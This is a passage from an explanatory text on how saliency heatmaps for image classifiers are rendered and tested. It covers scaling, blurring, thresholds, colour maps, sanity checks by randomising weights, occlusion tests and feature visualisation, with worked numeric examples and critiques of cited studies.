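Capping the top 1% of scores in a 224 by 224 image affects about 500 pixels, enough to fill a 22 by 22 square. If the highest scores are close together, the cap can remove all the differences within the part of the picture that interests the reader most. In the six-region example, clipping absolute values at 0.4 gives the cat, the paws and the face the same top colour, even though the face's score is five times that of the paws and the cat is the strongest evidence against "dog". Flat patches of the top colour are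 a warning that clipping may have hidden such differences.

In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, a study of coloured medical and biological images, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) clipped 200 microscope images of cell nuclei at a value of 255, though the original format can store values up to 65,535. This affected 197 of the images. In the median image, 24% of the pixels ended up at the maximum, and in the worst case 45% did. Attribution scores can be clipped in the same way. The share of clipped pixels is easy to compute, and readers can use it to judge how much detail the hottest areas may have lost if the caption includes it.

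### A separate scale for each image or one for all

Suppose the same method gives a second photograph scores a hundred times smaller, from −0.008 for the cat to 0.02 for the dog's face. The rows of prepared values in the table would be the same if the clipping point shrank by the same factor, as it does when the software sets it at a percentile. The two heatmaps would then be identical, although almost nothing in the second photograph affected the output. Such small scores can occur when the network barely responds to an image, or when the target is a probability close to 100%.

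Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) observe in *CHiQPM* that typical saliency methods, and the software available for them, stretch each map to the full range of values no matter how strongly the network responded. They accept that this can be reasonable when the map only has to show which parts of the image supported a decision the network has already made. But their own model identifies a bird from a handful of features, such as a red eye, and the reader needs to know whether the model detected each feature at all.

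One test photograph shows a bronzed cowbird whose pale red eye is hard to see. The model's red-eye feature barely responded to it. If the software stretched the map for this feature to the full range, the faint response would become a bright spot, and a reader would think the model had clearly detected a red eye.

To prevent this, Norrenbrock and colleagues multiply each map by a factor that depends on the feature's activation:

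value to be coloured = (activation at this point / highest activation in this map) × min(feature's activation for this image / its typical activation, 1)

The typical activation is the average over the training images in which the feature is active. If the typical activation is 3 but the feature reaches only 0.3 in this image, the hottest point in the map is 0.1. Because the reference value comes from the training images, the method works on a new photograph without a second one for comparison. The scale stops at the typical activation, so all activations above that level look the same.

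The method also needs features that are either clearly on or clearly off. Their model scored 99.9 out of 100 on a measure of this separation for bird photographs, while an ordinary network scored 74.4. A typical activation would be harder to define in a network whose features respond a little to almost everything.

A simpler solution is to use one colour scale for a whole set of images. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, compared ways of drawing heatmaps of where people look in a photograph. When each image had its own scale, the map for people who looked almost evenly across a scene could appear as intense as the map for people who all stared at the same spot. A shared scale made the images comparable, but it hid the weaker patterns.

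Agrawal and colleagues combine colours with contour lines. The colours show how far the density of gaze at each point exceeds the density expected if people looked everywhere equally, so an almost even map stays pale. The contour lines mark fixed multiples of that even density, which lets the reader see smaller peaks and judge their size.

Attribution maps could borrow this idea with some changes. Gaze densities always sum to one, which gives every image the same reference point. Attribution scores have no such reference, and lines at fixed multiples of a positive value cannot represent negative scores. The maker would have to supply a reference from elsewhere, such as the typical activation in *CHiQPM*.

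A shared colour scale makes sense only if the scores measure the same thing. Two photographs explained with the same method, model, target and baseline rule can share a scale, but a gradient map and an integrated gradients map cannot. When a separate scale for each image is the better choice, a colour bar labelled with the original scores helps by showing the reader that the hottest colour stands for, for example, 2.0 in one picture and 0.02 in the other.

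### Smoothing and enlarging

Gradient maps tend to be speckled, and blurring them makes it easier to see which general area has high scores. A blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. (SmoothGrad is not a blur of this kind, despite its name.) A drawback of blurring is that it spreads scores into places that had none.

The result also depends on whether the software blurs the map before or after taking absolute values. Suppose the cat sits next to the dog's face, and the blur averages the two regions. Their scores of −0.8 and 2.0 average to 0.6. If the software takes absolute values first, the average is 1.4. Opposing evidence cancels out only when the blur comes first, so "we smoothed the map and took absolute values" is an incomplete description unless it also specifies the order.

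Lee, Lei and colleagues' *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a longer chain of such steps. Their system finds the part of an object that a person would use for an action, such as the mattress for "sit on bed". It uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer. The raw scores are attention weights, numbers inside the model that determine how much each patch of the image feeds into each word.

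Lee and colleagues use a mask from another model to remove everything outside the object, enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image, and divide by the maximum. They then raise each value to the power of 0.75, blur the result and apply min-max scaling.

The power raises low values and leaves the maximum unchanged. In the example, it would raise the grass from 0.05 to 0.11 and the paws from 0.20 to 0.30, so the face would be about three times as hot as the paws instead of five times. The blur is also strong, with a standard deviation of 5% of the image's shorter side. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a single bright point would become a spot about 120 pixels wide, measured at half its peak brightness. Blurring lowers the peak, but the final scaling raises it back to 1, so nobody can tell from the finished picture whether a bright area began as a broad region or a single point.

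Lee and colleagues do this because a few patches often absorb a disproportionate share of the attention, and they want the bright area to cover the whole useful part of the object. They judge their heatmaps by how well the maps match regions that people have marked, and the steps are legitimate for that purpose. The picture is less suitable as a record of what the model responded to. For example, the mask keeps the heat on or near the object even if much of the attention went to the background. The mask also has a large effect on the result. In 40 crowded scenes, agreement with people's markings scored 1.665 when the mask was right and 1.168 when it was wrong (higher is better).

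Maps from methods that score a coarse grid also need to be enlarged. The simplest way is to give every pixel in a block the score of its grid cell, which produces visible squares. Most software instead uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring cells gradually. If one cell has a score of 0.2 and the next has 1.0, the pixels halfway between them get 0.6, a score the method never computed. The squares look less natural on a photograph than the smooth version, but they show the true level of detail.

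Readers can miss the enlargement of the grid even in careful work. Norrenbrock and colleagues leave it out of the formulas in *CHiQPM* and mention it in one sentence afterwards.

Some maps are smooth before they are rendered. RISE, for instance, makes its random patterns by enlarging small grids with bilinear interpolation, so the hidden areas have soft edges. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids with fewer than about six cells to a side quickly gave stable but coarse maps. Grids with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless the program used over 10,000 random patterns. The softness of a RISE map therefore depends largely on the grid size, and a caption that lists only the rendering steps would not explain it.

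### Thresholds

A threshold turns a heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above some value and removing the rest. This is useful because readers can measure the outline's area or compare it with one drawn by an expert. But the outline no longer shows how scores differ inside it or which pixels fell just below the threshold, and its sharp edge suggests a precision that the scores may not have.

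The threshold is often a percentile. At the 90th percentile, for example, the software keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in every image, even one in which all the scores are close to zero. The size of the highlighted area therefore does not indicate how much of the image the network relied on.

The choice of threshold is a more serious problem when it depends on the right answer. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans, and made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and two related methods. They then turned each heatmap into an outline of the tumour. For every test image, they tried thresholds from the 70th to the 97th percentile and kept the one whose outline best matched the reference outline supplied with the scan. The chosen thresholds ranged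 from the 71st percentile, which keeps 29% of the image, to the 96th, which keeps 4%.

Nguezet and colleagues measured the match with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The six-region example shows how tuning the threshold raises this score. If the software uses absolute values, the three hottest regions are the face, the cat and the paws, in that order. A person's outline of the dog covers the face and the paws. Keeping only the hottest region gives a Dice score of 0.67, keeping two gives 0.5, and keeping three gives 0.8, so someone who already has the outline will keep three.

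Now suppose the method produces the same map for a second photograph, in which the dog is visible only in the hottest region. Keeping one region gives a perfect score of 1, and keeping three gives 0.5. Tuning the threshold to each photograph gives an average score of 0.9, while the best single threshold for both gives 0.83. The map is the same for both photographs, so the improvement comes entirely from the outlines that the person drew.

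The result is therefore circular as evidence that the heatmaps locate tumours, because the reference outline helps to produce the outline that the researchers then compare with it, in particular by supplying the tumour's size. Leaving aside some later tidying of the outlines, the score after tuning can never be lower than the score at any single threshold in the same range, so it is best read as an upper limit. Nobody could repeat the procedure for a new patient without already having an outline of the tumour.

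Even with this help, the average Dice scores were modest: 0.384 for Grad-CAM++, 0.248 for Grad-CAM and 0.236 for ScoreCAM. All three methods had the same advantage, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. Nguezet and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch mainly to the coarse resolution of the heatmaps, and they do not list the choice of threshold as a limitation. They recommend heatmap-based outlines for clinics that have few expert outlines, but their procedure needs expert outlines twice, because they also trained the networks to reproduce them.

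The threshold also affects the report a doctor would read. Nguezet and colleagues match the outline to a brain atlas and pass the result to a language model, which writes the report. One report puts 64.10% of the tumour's overlap in the front part of the cingulate gyrus and 32.46% in the insular cortex. A different threshold could change these percentages, but the two decimal places make them look like measurements of the tumour.

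A fairer test would choose one threshold using a separate set of images and then apply it unchanged to the test images. The scores would probably be lower, but they would show how well the heatmaps perform when nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Colour

A colour map assigns a colour to each scaled value. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, saliency maps typically use jet, a rainbow that runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. Its strong contrasts make a heatmap stand out against a grey or natural-looking photograph, and many readers already associate red with "hot".

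Researchers who study perception have criticised rainbow colour maps for years. Vohra and colleagues cite several of these critiques, including David Borland and Russell Taylor's 2007 article "Rainbow color map (still) considered harmful". They say that a rainbow map can show features that are not in the data and hide real ones.

Both effects come from the way jet changes in lightness and hue. Its brightest colours, cyan and yellow, are in the middle, and both ends are dark. With absolute values in the six-region example, the cat at 0.40 would be bright turquoise and the dog's face at 1 would be dark red, so a reader might notice the cat first. In a black-and-white printout, the highest and lowest scores would both look dark. Jet's hue also changes quickly in some places, so a reader may see a boundary where the scores change gradually.

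Colour maps such as viridis, which runs from dark purple to yellow, avoid these problems because they get steadily lighter as the score rises. The order of the scores therefore survives in a black-and-white copy. Viridis is Matplotlib's default for an array with one value per pixel, but it is a poor choice for signed scores because nothing in it marks the position of zero.

Signed scores need a diverging colour map, which has a neutral colour such as white in the middle and a different hue on each side. Its limits must be equally far from zero. If the colours in the example run from −2 to 2, the sky is white, the cat is light blue and the face is dark red. If the software uses the smallest and largest scores as the limits, white falls at 0.6, halfway between −0.8 and 2.0. The sky, the grass and the paws would turn blue, and the reader would read the dog's paws as evidence against "dog".

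Even well-designed colours can affect a reader's judgement. Vohra and colleagues mention research in which adding colour to mammograms could change how well people detected lesions, even with a calibrated lightness scale. In their own experiment, they showed four vision-language AI models 64 chest X-rays in grey and in five colour maps that get steadily lighter, including viridis. They asked one question about each X-ray, such as whether it showed signs of a collapsed lung, and repeated it three times for each colour map. They told the models to ignore the colours.

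Such models can give different answers even when the image stays the same, so Vohra and colleagues also estimated how often the majority answer would change by chance if the X-ray stayed grey. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one coloured version changed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, compared with about 4 expected by chance. For GPT-5.4, the majority answer changed on 16, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 54% of the questions correctly in grey and 32% to 41% in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often. The 14 changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro were within the range expected by chance, though in a separate statistical test the answers of all four models depended on the colours to some degree.

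The experiment shows that changing an image's colours can change a model's answer, even when the underlying numbers stay the same and the colour map is a recommended one. However, it used X-rays rather than attribution heatmaps and did not include human readers.

### Laying the heatmap over the photograph

The last step usually blends the heatmap with the photograph, so that readers can see which object lies under a hot region. In the version that Norrenbrock and colleagues describe, an opacity setting, β, determines how much of the mixture comes from the heatmap:

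blended colour = β × heatmap colour + (1 − β) × photograph colour

Each pixel in the blended image depends on both original images, so the same score can produce different colours. At an opacity of 0.5, pure red turns into dark red over a black pixel and pink over a white one. A reader who compares these colours with a colour bar will conclude that the two scores differ. *CHiQPM* also divides the blended image by its largest value, which can brighten the whole picture and move its colours further from those on the bar. People may also misjudge the scores in other ways. Vohra and colleagues report research showing that people infer quantity from lightness and apparent opacity, and that the background colour influences the inference.

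No opacity setting works well for everything. A high setting hides the photograph's details where the reader most wants to see them. A low setting makes moderate scores hard to distinguish from the photograph's colours. The jet colour map also tints the whole background blue, because it gives even a score of zero a colour. Some makers avoid this by increasing the opacity with the score, but weak scores then become almost invisible.

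It is safer to print the photograph, the heatmap with its colour bar, and the blended image side by side. The reader can then use the blended image to find the object and the heatmap to judge the scores.

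## Testing whether a map depends on the model

Even a carefully rendered heatmap is of little use if its scores don't depend on what the network learned. Nobody has a correct map to compare it with, but a weaker check is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and recompute the map. If the map stays the same, it did not depend on those weights, however sensible it looks.

Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One randomises the weights of a trained network, and the other randomises the labels of the training data.

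### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a saliency map made from a trained network for one photograph and one target. The researchers replace the weights of the last layer with random values and make another map for the same photograph and target. They then randomise the next layer down as well, make a new map, and continue until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. Randomising the last layer, which produces the class scores, is enough to ruin the classification.

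The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the model's weights became random, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps looked the same at every stage. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine lines from guided backpropagation, failed too.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem in a medical example. They used guided backpropagation to produce a map for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, then produced another after randomising all its weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could not tell from the second map that the network had learned nothing.

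The label test compared the maps of a network trained on correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 7 might carry the label "2". The second network was trained until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of its training images. It could do this only by memorising the images one by one, and it did no better than guessing on new images. For example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

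The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed in both tests, but the shape of the bird or digit remained visible. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

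### Why a random network can produce a sensible map

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image. The edge detector uses no network or training, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map may take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird, even though any program that finds outlines would have drawn the same thing.

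They explain how this can happen with a network that has just one layer. It moves a filter of 3 by 3 weights across a greyscale image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. Each pixel contributes to the results at nine neighbouring positions, and its gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to the positive ones:

gradient for a pixel = Σ (connecting weight × 1 if the result is positive, or × 0 if it is negative)

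In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some results may be positive and others negative, which gives the pixels there a different gradient. The edge can therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks, but don't prove it.

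Untrained networks also retain a lot of information about an image. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop paper, cites an example from Alain and Bengio in which a simple classifier misread only 2% of handwritten digits when its inputs came from an untrained convolutional network. A map that ignores the learned weights may still reflect the network's structure, but most people who look at a heatmap want to know what the network learned.

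### Measuring how similar two maps are

Since people can be misled by appearances, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps numerically. They used four measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation of signed scores | The order of the pixels, from the most negative score to the most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute scores | The order of the pixels by size of score, ignoring the sign |
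| Structural similarity (SSIM) | The average, variation and pattern of scores in small patches |
| Correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG) | The directions of the edges in each block of the map |

All four similarity measures give 1 for identical maps. To find out what they give for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value indicates a real similarity.

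The measures can give conflicting results, however. For integrated gradients and gradient times input on ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The other three measures still showed marked similarity, consistent with the outline of the bird remaining visible.

The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, but their SSIM values stayed close to each other, at the top of the range. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a method "passed the sanity checks" unless the report names the measure.

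### The dispute over signs and black pixels

The choice of measure had already caused a dispute. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues claimed that networks with random weights produce explanations that are visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied that the explanations seemed insensitive to the weights because Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels that score zero whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly had helped to develop integrated gradients, and they examined only that method, on the MNIST digits.

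The two-pixel image from earlier shows both problems. Its first pixel is black, its second is white, and the model is 3x₁ − 2x₂. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the scores (0, −2). If randomising the weights turns the model into −x₁ + 4x₂, the scores become (0, 4), so the second pixel now raises the output instead of lowering it. But if the software takes absolute values and divides by the largest, both maps come out as (0, 1). Almost any other weights would give the same map, because the black pixel always scores zero, which leaves the white pixel with the largest absolute score.

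In a typical MNIST image, nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for every network, so they rank below the other pixels in any map of absolute scores. This raises the rank correlation between two maps even if their remaining scores have nothing in common. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. If the other two score 1 and 2 in one map and 2 and 1 in the other, their order is reversed, but the rank correlation over all ten pixels is still 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly showed the same effect with two lists that had zeros in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers in the rest. The rank correlation between the lists was above 0.8.

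They then randomised a digit classifier from the top layer down and compared the integrated gradients maps in three ways, averaging over 50 images:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute scores, without the black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0 |

The value of 0.4 is about what chance would produce, so it is not evidence of a remaining similarity. With a black baseline, brighter pixels tend to get larger scores in both maps, even if the gradients are unrelated. When Sundararajan and Taly replaced the gradients with random numbers, the average correlation was 0.424.

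Adebayo and colleagues included both signed and absolute correlations in *Sanity Checks*, and their results confirm that the signs change. But they kept their main objection. The bird remained recognisable in the integrated gradients maps after several stages of randomisation. They also thought an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one. Drawing positive and negative scores in different colours did not solve this, because the digit kept its shape when its colours changed.

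There is a similar disagreement about the size of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero as they randomised more of the network, which is further evidence that the scores depend on the weights. Scaling each map separately removes this evidence from the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1. They acknowledged that this could hide such properties, but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the maps.

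The two sides therefore agree on the numbers but test different things. Sundararajan and Taly test the scores, and the signed scores depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues are more concerned with the viewer's impression, and a viewer can learn little about the weights from seeing a recognisable bird. Someone who sees both maps side by side may notice that red strokes have turned blue, but a reader usually has only one map, and either version looks plausible alone. Sundararajan and Taly concede that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the difference. Neither side ran an experiment with viewers, so neither tested its claims about what people would conclude.

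### How much a low similarity proves

*Sanity Checks* treats the tests as a way to rule methods out. Some researchers have also used the results to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change in the map is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does poorly in such rankings. LRP divides the model's output among the neurons of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels.

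Their simplest objection is that random noise gets an excellent score. Suppose a method ignores both the network and the photograph and fills the map with new random numbers each time. Its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common, so it appears highly sensitive to the weights. SSIM shows why. For each pair of patches A and B, it multiplies a term for the averages by this one:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

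Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within each patch, C₂ is a small constant, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive if the same pixels tend to score high in both patches. For unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average, so the term is close to zero. Binder and colleagues think this helps explain why gradient maps, which are often noisy, get good results.

They also argue that an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. In one test, they kept the lower layers of VGG-16 as trained and randomised the layers above them. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should score near zero both before and after. Neurons that respond strongly to an image are also likely to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose two equally large groups of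 neurons feed into the next layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as high as any in the other. According to a theorem in the paper, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger one.

Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the end of ResNet-34 and found that the class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. A faithful map should not change much when the output has hardly changed.

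These arguments are convincing for networks that are only partly random. They don't account for the failure of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no learned weights were left. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the similarity score only to establish whether randomisation had an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out parts of the image the network does not respond to, or the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. But such corrections are hard to define and may differ between networks, whereas the original test works for all networks.

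The images used for the test also matter. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue, using experiments on simple tasks of their own, that the tasks in the original experiments distorted the results. This could happen with MNIST, where each image contains a digit on an empty background. A network that memorises shuffled labels has to use the digit's pixels, just like a network that learns the correct labels, so the maps of both should highlight the digit. On images with several objects, the two networks could rely on different areas, and a good method would have more chance to show the difference.

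Researchers have continued to use the test without paying much attention to these objections. For example, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) present a classifier that computes each class score as a sum of contributions from separate image patches. They randomised its weights and reported "absolute" rank and Pearson correlations below 0.5 between the old and new maps, which they took as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The contributions can be positive or negative, but absolute correlations do not show whether the signs changed. A low correlation is also evidence only that the map depends on the weights, not that it highlights the right regions, since random noise would have scored even lower.

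### Testing a map by covering parts of the image

To find out whether a map highlights the right regions, researchers can change the image and leave the network alone. They cover the highest-scoring pixels first, then the next highest, and record how the output falls. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a common way to summarise this for an image after L steps:

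score for the map = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σₖ (output for the full image − output after step k)

Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.9 for the full photograph. Covering two regions in the order one map ranks them reduces it to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The drops from the original value are 0.4 and 0.6, so the map's score is 1.0 / 3, or 0.33. Another map ranks the same regions in the opposite order, and the probability falls to 0.8 and then to 0.3. Its score is only 0.7 / 3, or 0.23, because it ranked the less important region first. Researchers can also start with the lowest-scoring pixels, and then a slow fall is better. Another version covers pixels one at a time and calculates the correlation between each pixel's attribution score and the drop in the output.

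Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the weight test.

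The two results are compatible, because a map can mark pixels that matter to a network without depending on its weights. Image classifiers use the edges and textures of objects, which blurring removes. A method that only found the edges of the main object might therefore do well in this test with any competent classifier. Such a map could help someone choose which pixels to cover to change the output, but it would not help a developer find out what has gone wrong in a particular network.

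Occlusion tests also have weaknesses. As in the comparison of baselines, covering pixels creates unfamiliar images, and the result can depend on what replaces the pixels. Tomsett and colleagues tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on a network that classifies small colour photographs, replacing pixels with either the average colour or random colours. Details such as this choice significantly affected the results. They also found that a measure may not consistently rank the methods in the same order from image to image, and that different measures did not seem to capture the same property. An average over thousands of images may hide these problems, but a doctor or engineer often has to rely on a single map.

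Covering pixels can also mislead when either of two features is enough to produce the output. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" if at least one of two features is present. If both are present, covering one doesn't change the answer, so the feature covered first appears useless.

To avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images, researchers can remove the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images and train a new network on what is left. If its accuracy drops sharply, the pixels contained important information. This approach, called ROAR, can assess a method as a whole but not an individual map. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test can also wrongly reject a map that correctly identified the feature the original network relied on. This happens when the new network can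 do equally well with another feature, so its accuracy does not drop.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct test uses a task in which the researchers know which inputs matter. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) does this with short lists of numbers and logical rules instead of photographs. For example, the answer might be "true" only if inputs A and B are both true, while input C never affects it. When A and B are both true, both are needed to determine the answer, so both should score higher than C. When A is false and B is true, A alone determines the answer.

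Schwenke and Atzmueller combined such rules into 21 datasets and tested 14 saliency methods. Their main results include only networks that answered every case correctly. They counted how often a method gave a necessary input a lower score than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Integrated gradients did best on average, with an error rate of about 26%, compared with 45% for KernelSHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM. All the methods did poorly on rules that require exactly one input to be true, perhaps because each input's effect then depends on the others, which a single score per input cannot express.

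Schwenke and Atzmueller also compared three ways of treating negative scores. Leaving them unchanged worked best for some methods, including Grad-CAM, and setting them to zero worked best for others, such as KernelSHAP. Taking absolute values worked best for integrated gradients, although Sundararajan and Taly had objected to this step. The objection and the result are compatible, because an input can be necessary whether it pushes the output up or down, and the sign is not needed to find it. But Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the best treatment for each method using the same measure that they report, so the error rates are somewhat too low. On the other hand, a network that answers every case correctly may still react slightly to irrelevant inputs, in which case some of the errors come from the network rather than the method.

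For photographs, it is harder to know what a map should highlight. Researchers often add an artificial clue, such as a watermark, to one class of images and check whether the map highlights it. However, the network might ignore the clue and use the original content. According to Zhou and colleagues, this undermined an earlier test in which dogs and birds appeared against different backgrounds and the map was supposed to highlight the background. They found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

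To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, which made the original content useless for predicting the label. They then altered every image with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A network could therefore do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration. They trained 100 networks on different pairs of species and types of alteration, and 70% reached an accuracy above 95%.

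For these accurate networks, they calculated how much of the total attribution, in absolute values, fell within the altered area:

share of attribution = sum of absolute scores in the altered area / sum of absolute scores in the whole image

Ideally, close to 100% of a map's total score would fall inside the altered area. The tests covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in areas that covered 40% of the image. A map of random scores would have reached about 40%. The measure penalises noisy maps, because tiny scores across thousands of other pixels can add up to a large share of the total. A network may also respond a little to the bird without losing accuracy. But these effects probably don't explain the whole shortfall, since the accurate networks depended almost entirely on the alteration.

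The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at showing that its absence had led the network to choose the other label. A map for an image without a watermark may therefore mislead a reader about why the network gave its answer. The maps were also no better at revealing subtle alterations than obvious ones, although people need the most help with subtle ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before using it on a real model. The developer trains a similar model that has to rely on a known feature and checks whether the method highlights that feature. The planted feature should resemble the problem the developer is worried about, because the results varied considerably with the type of alteration. For example, a method that finds a watermark may still miss a slight change in brightness.

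## Making and reading feature visualisations

Researchers can test a saliency map by covering parts of the photograph, but a feature visualisation has no photograph to cover. Its pixels depend partly on the network and partly on its maker's choices, such as the starting image and the constraints on the result. Readers who want to learn about the network have to separate these two influences.

### Following the gradient

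Activation maximisation raises a neuron's activation by changing the image in small steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives each step as:

new image = old image + η × gradient of the activation with respect to the image

The learning rate, η, determines how much the image changes in one step. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3x₁ − 2x₂, as in the two-pixel model from earlier. For a grey image, (0.5, 0.5), the activation is 0.5. The gradient is (3, −2), so one step with a learning rate of 0.05 changes the image to (0.65, 0.40), which has an activation of 1.15. After five steps the first pixel is white, the second is black, and the activation is 3, the highest this neuron can reach.

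The activation of a neuron in a real network has many peaks. The procedure usually climbs one near the starting image and may miss a higher one elsewhere, so different starting images can lead to different pictures.

The image also depends on whether the target is a class probability or a class score. The easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the other scores, as in the earlier softmax example, so the result may contain little that looks like a dog. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from class scores, but they say the reason may instead be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

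On a full-sized image, the plain procedure usually produces fine, noisy patterns, even with a carefully tuned learning rate. One cause is the way networks shrink an image from layer to layer. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the others fall under only one. The gradients therefore tend to alternate between large and small, which can leave a checkerboard pattern in the image. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation, but they don't claim to understand the noise fully.

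Another possibility is that networks use such patterns. *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (Nielsen, Grundeland et al., 2023) suggests that much of what an ordinary network learns is high-frequency noise, or patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Removing this noise from a visualisation makes the picture more accurate if the noise is only a by-product of the gradient calculation, but hides part of what the network learned if the network relies on it to classify photographs.

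### What regularisers contribute

Many regularisers subtract a penalty from the activation, so that the procedure maximises:

activation − λ × penalty

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. A common choice of penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so smoother images are penalised less. For two pixels it is |x₁ − x₂|. With λ = 2.5, the black-and-white image (1, 0) scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while an all-white image scores 1 − 0 = 1. The all-white image therefore scores higher, even though making the second pixel white lowers the activation. A reader who concluded from this image that the neuron responds to white in both places would be wrong about the second pixel.

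Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because an edge is an abrupt difference between neighbouring pixels too. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the result depends on whether the software blurs the whole image or only the change made in each step. Blurring the whole image blurs the traces of early steps repeatedly, so the final image is smoother than if each change is blurred only once.

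With random transformations, the software slightly shifts, rotates or resizes the image before each step, so a pattern builds up only if it activates the target in many slightly different positions. Fine noise tends to disappear because its effect mostly depends on exact alignment. In the two-pixel example, if the software swaps the pixels half the time, the average activation is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is highest for an all-white image. The image therefore loses the contrast between the pixels, even though this neuron responds to it.

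Recent work still uses these methods. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, random transformations and a penalty on large pixel values. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopts the transformations from *Feature Visualization* because the plain procedure often produces high-frequency artefacts.

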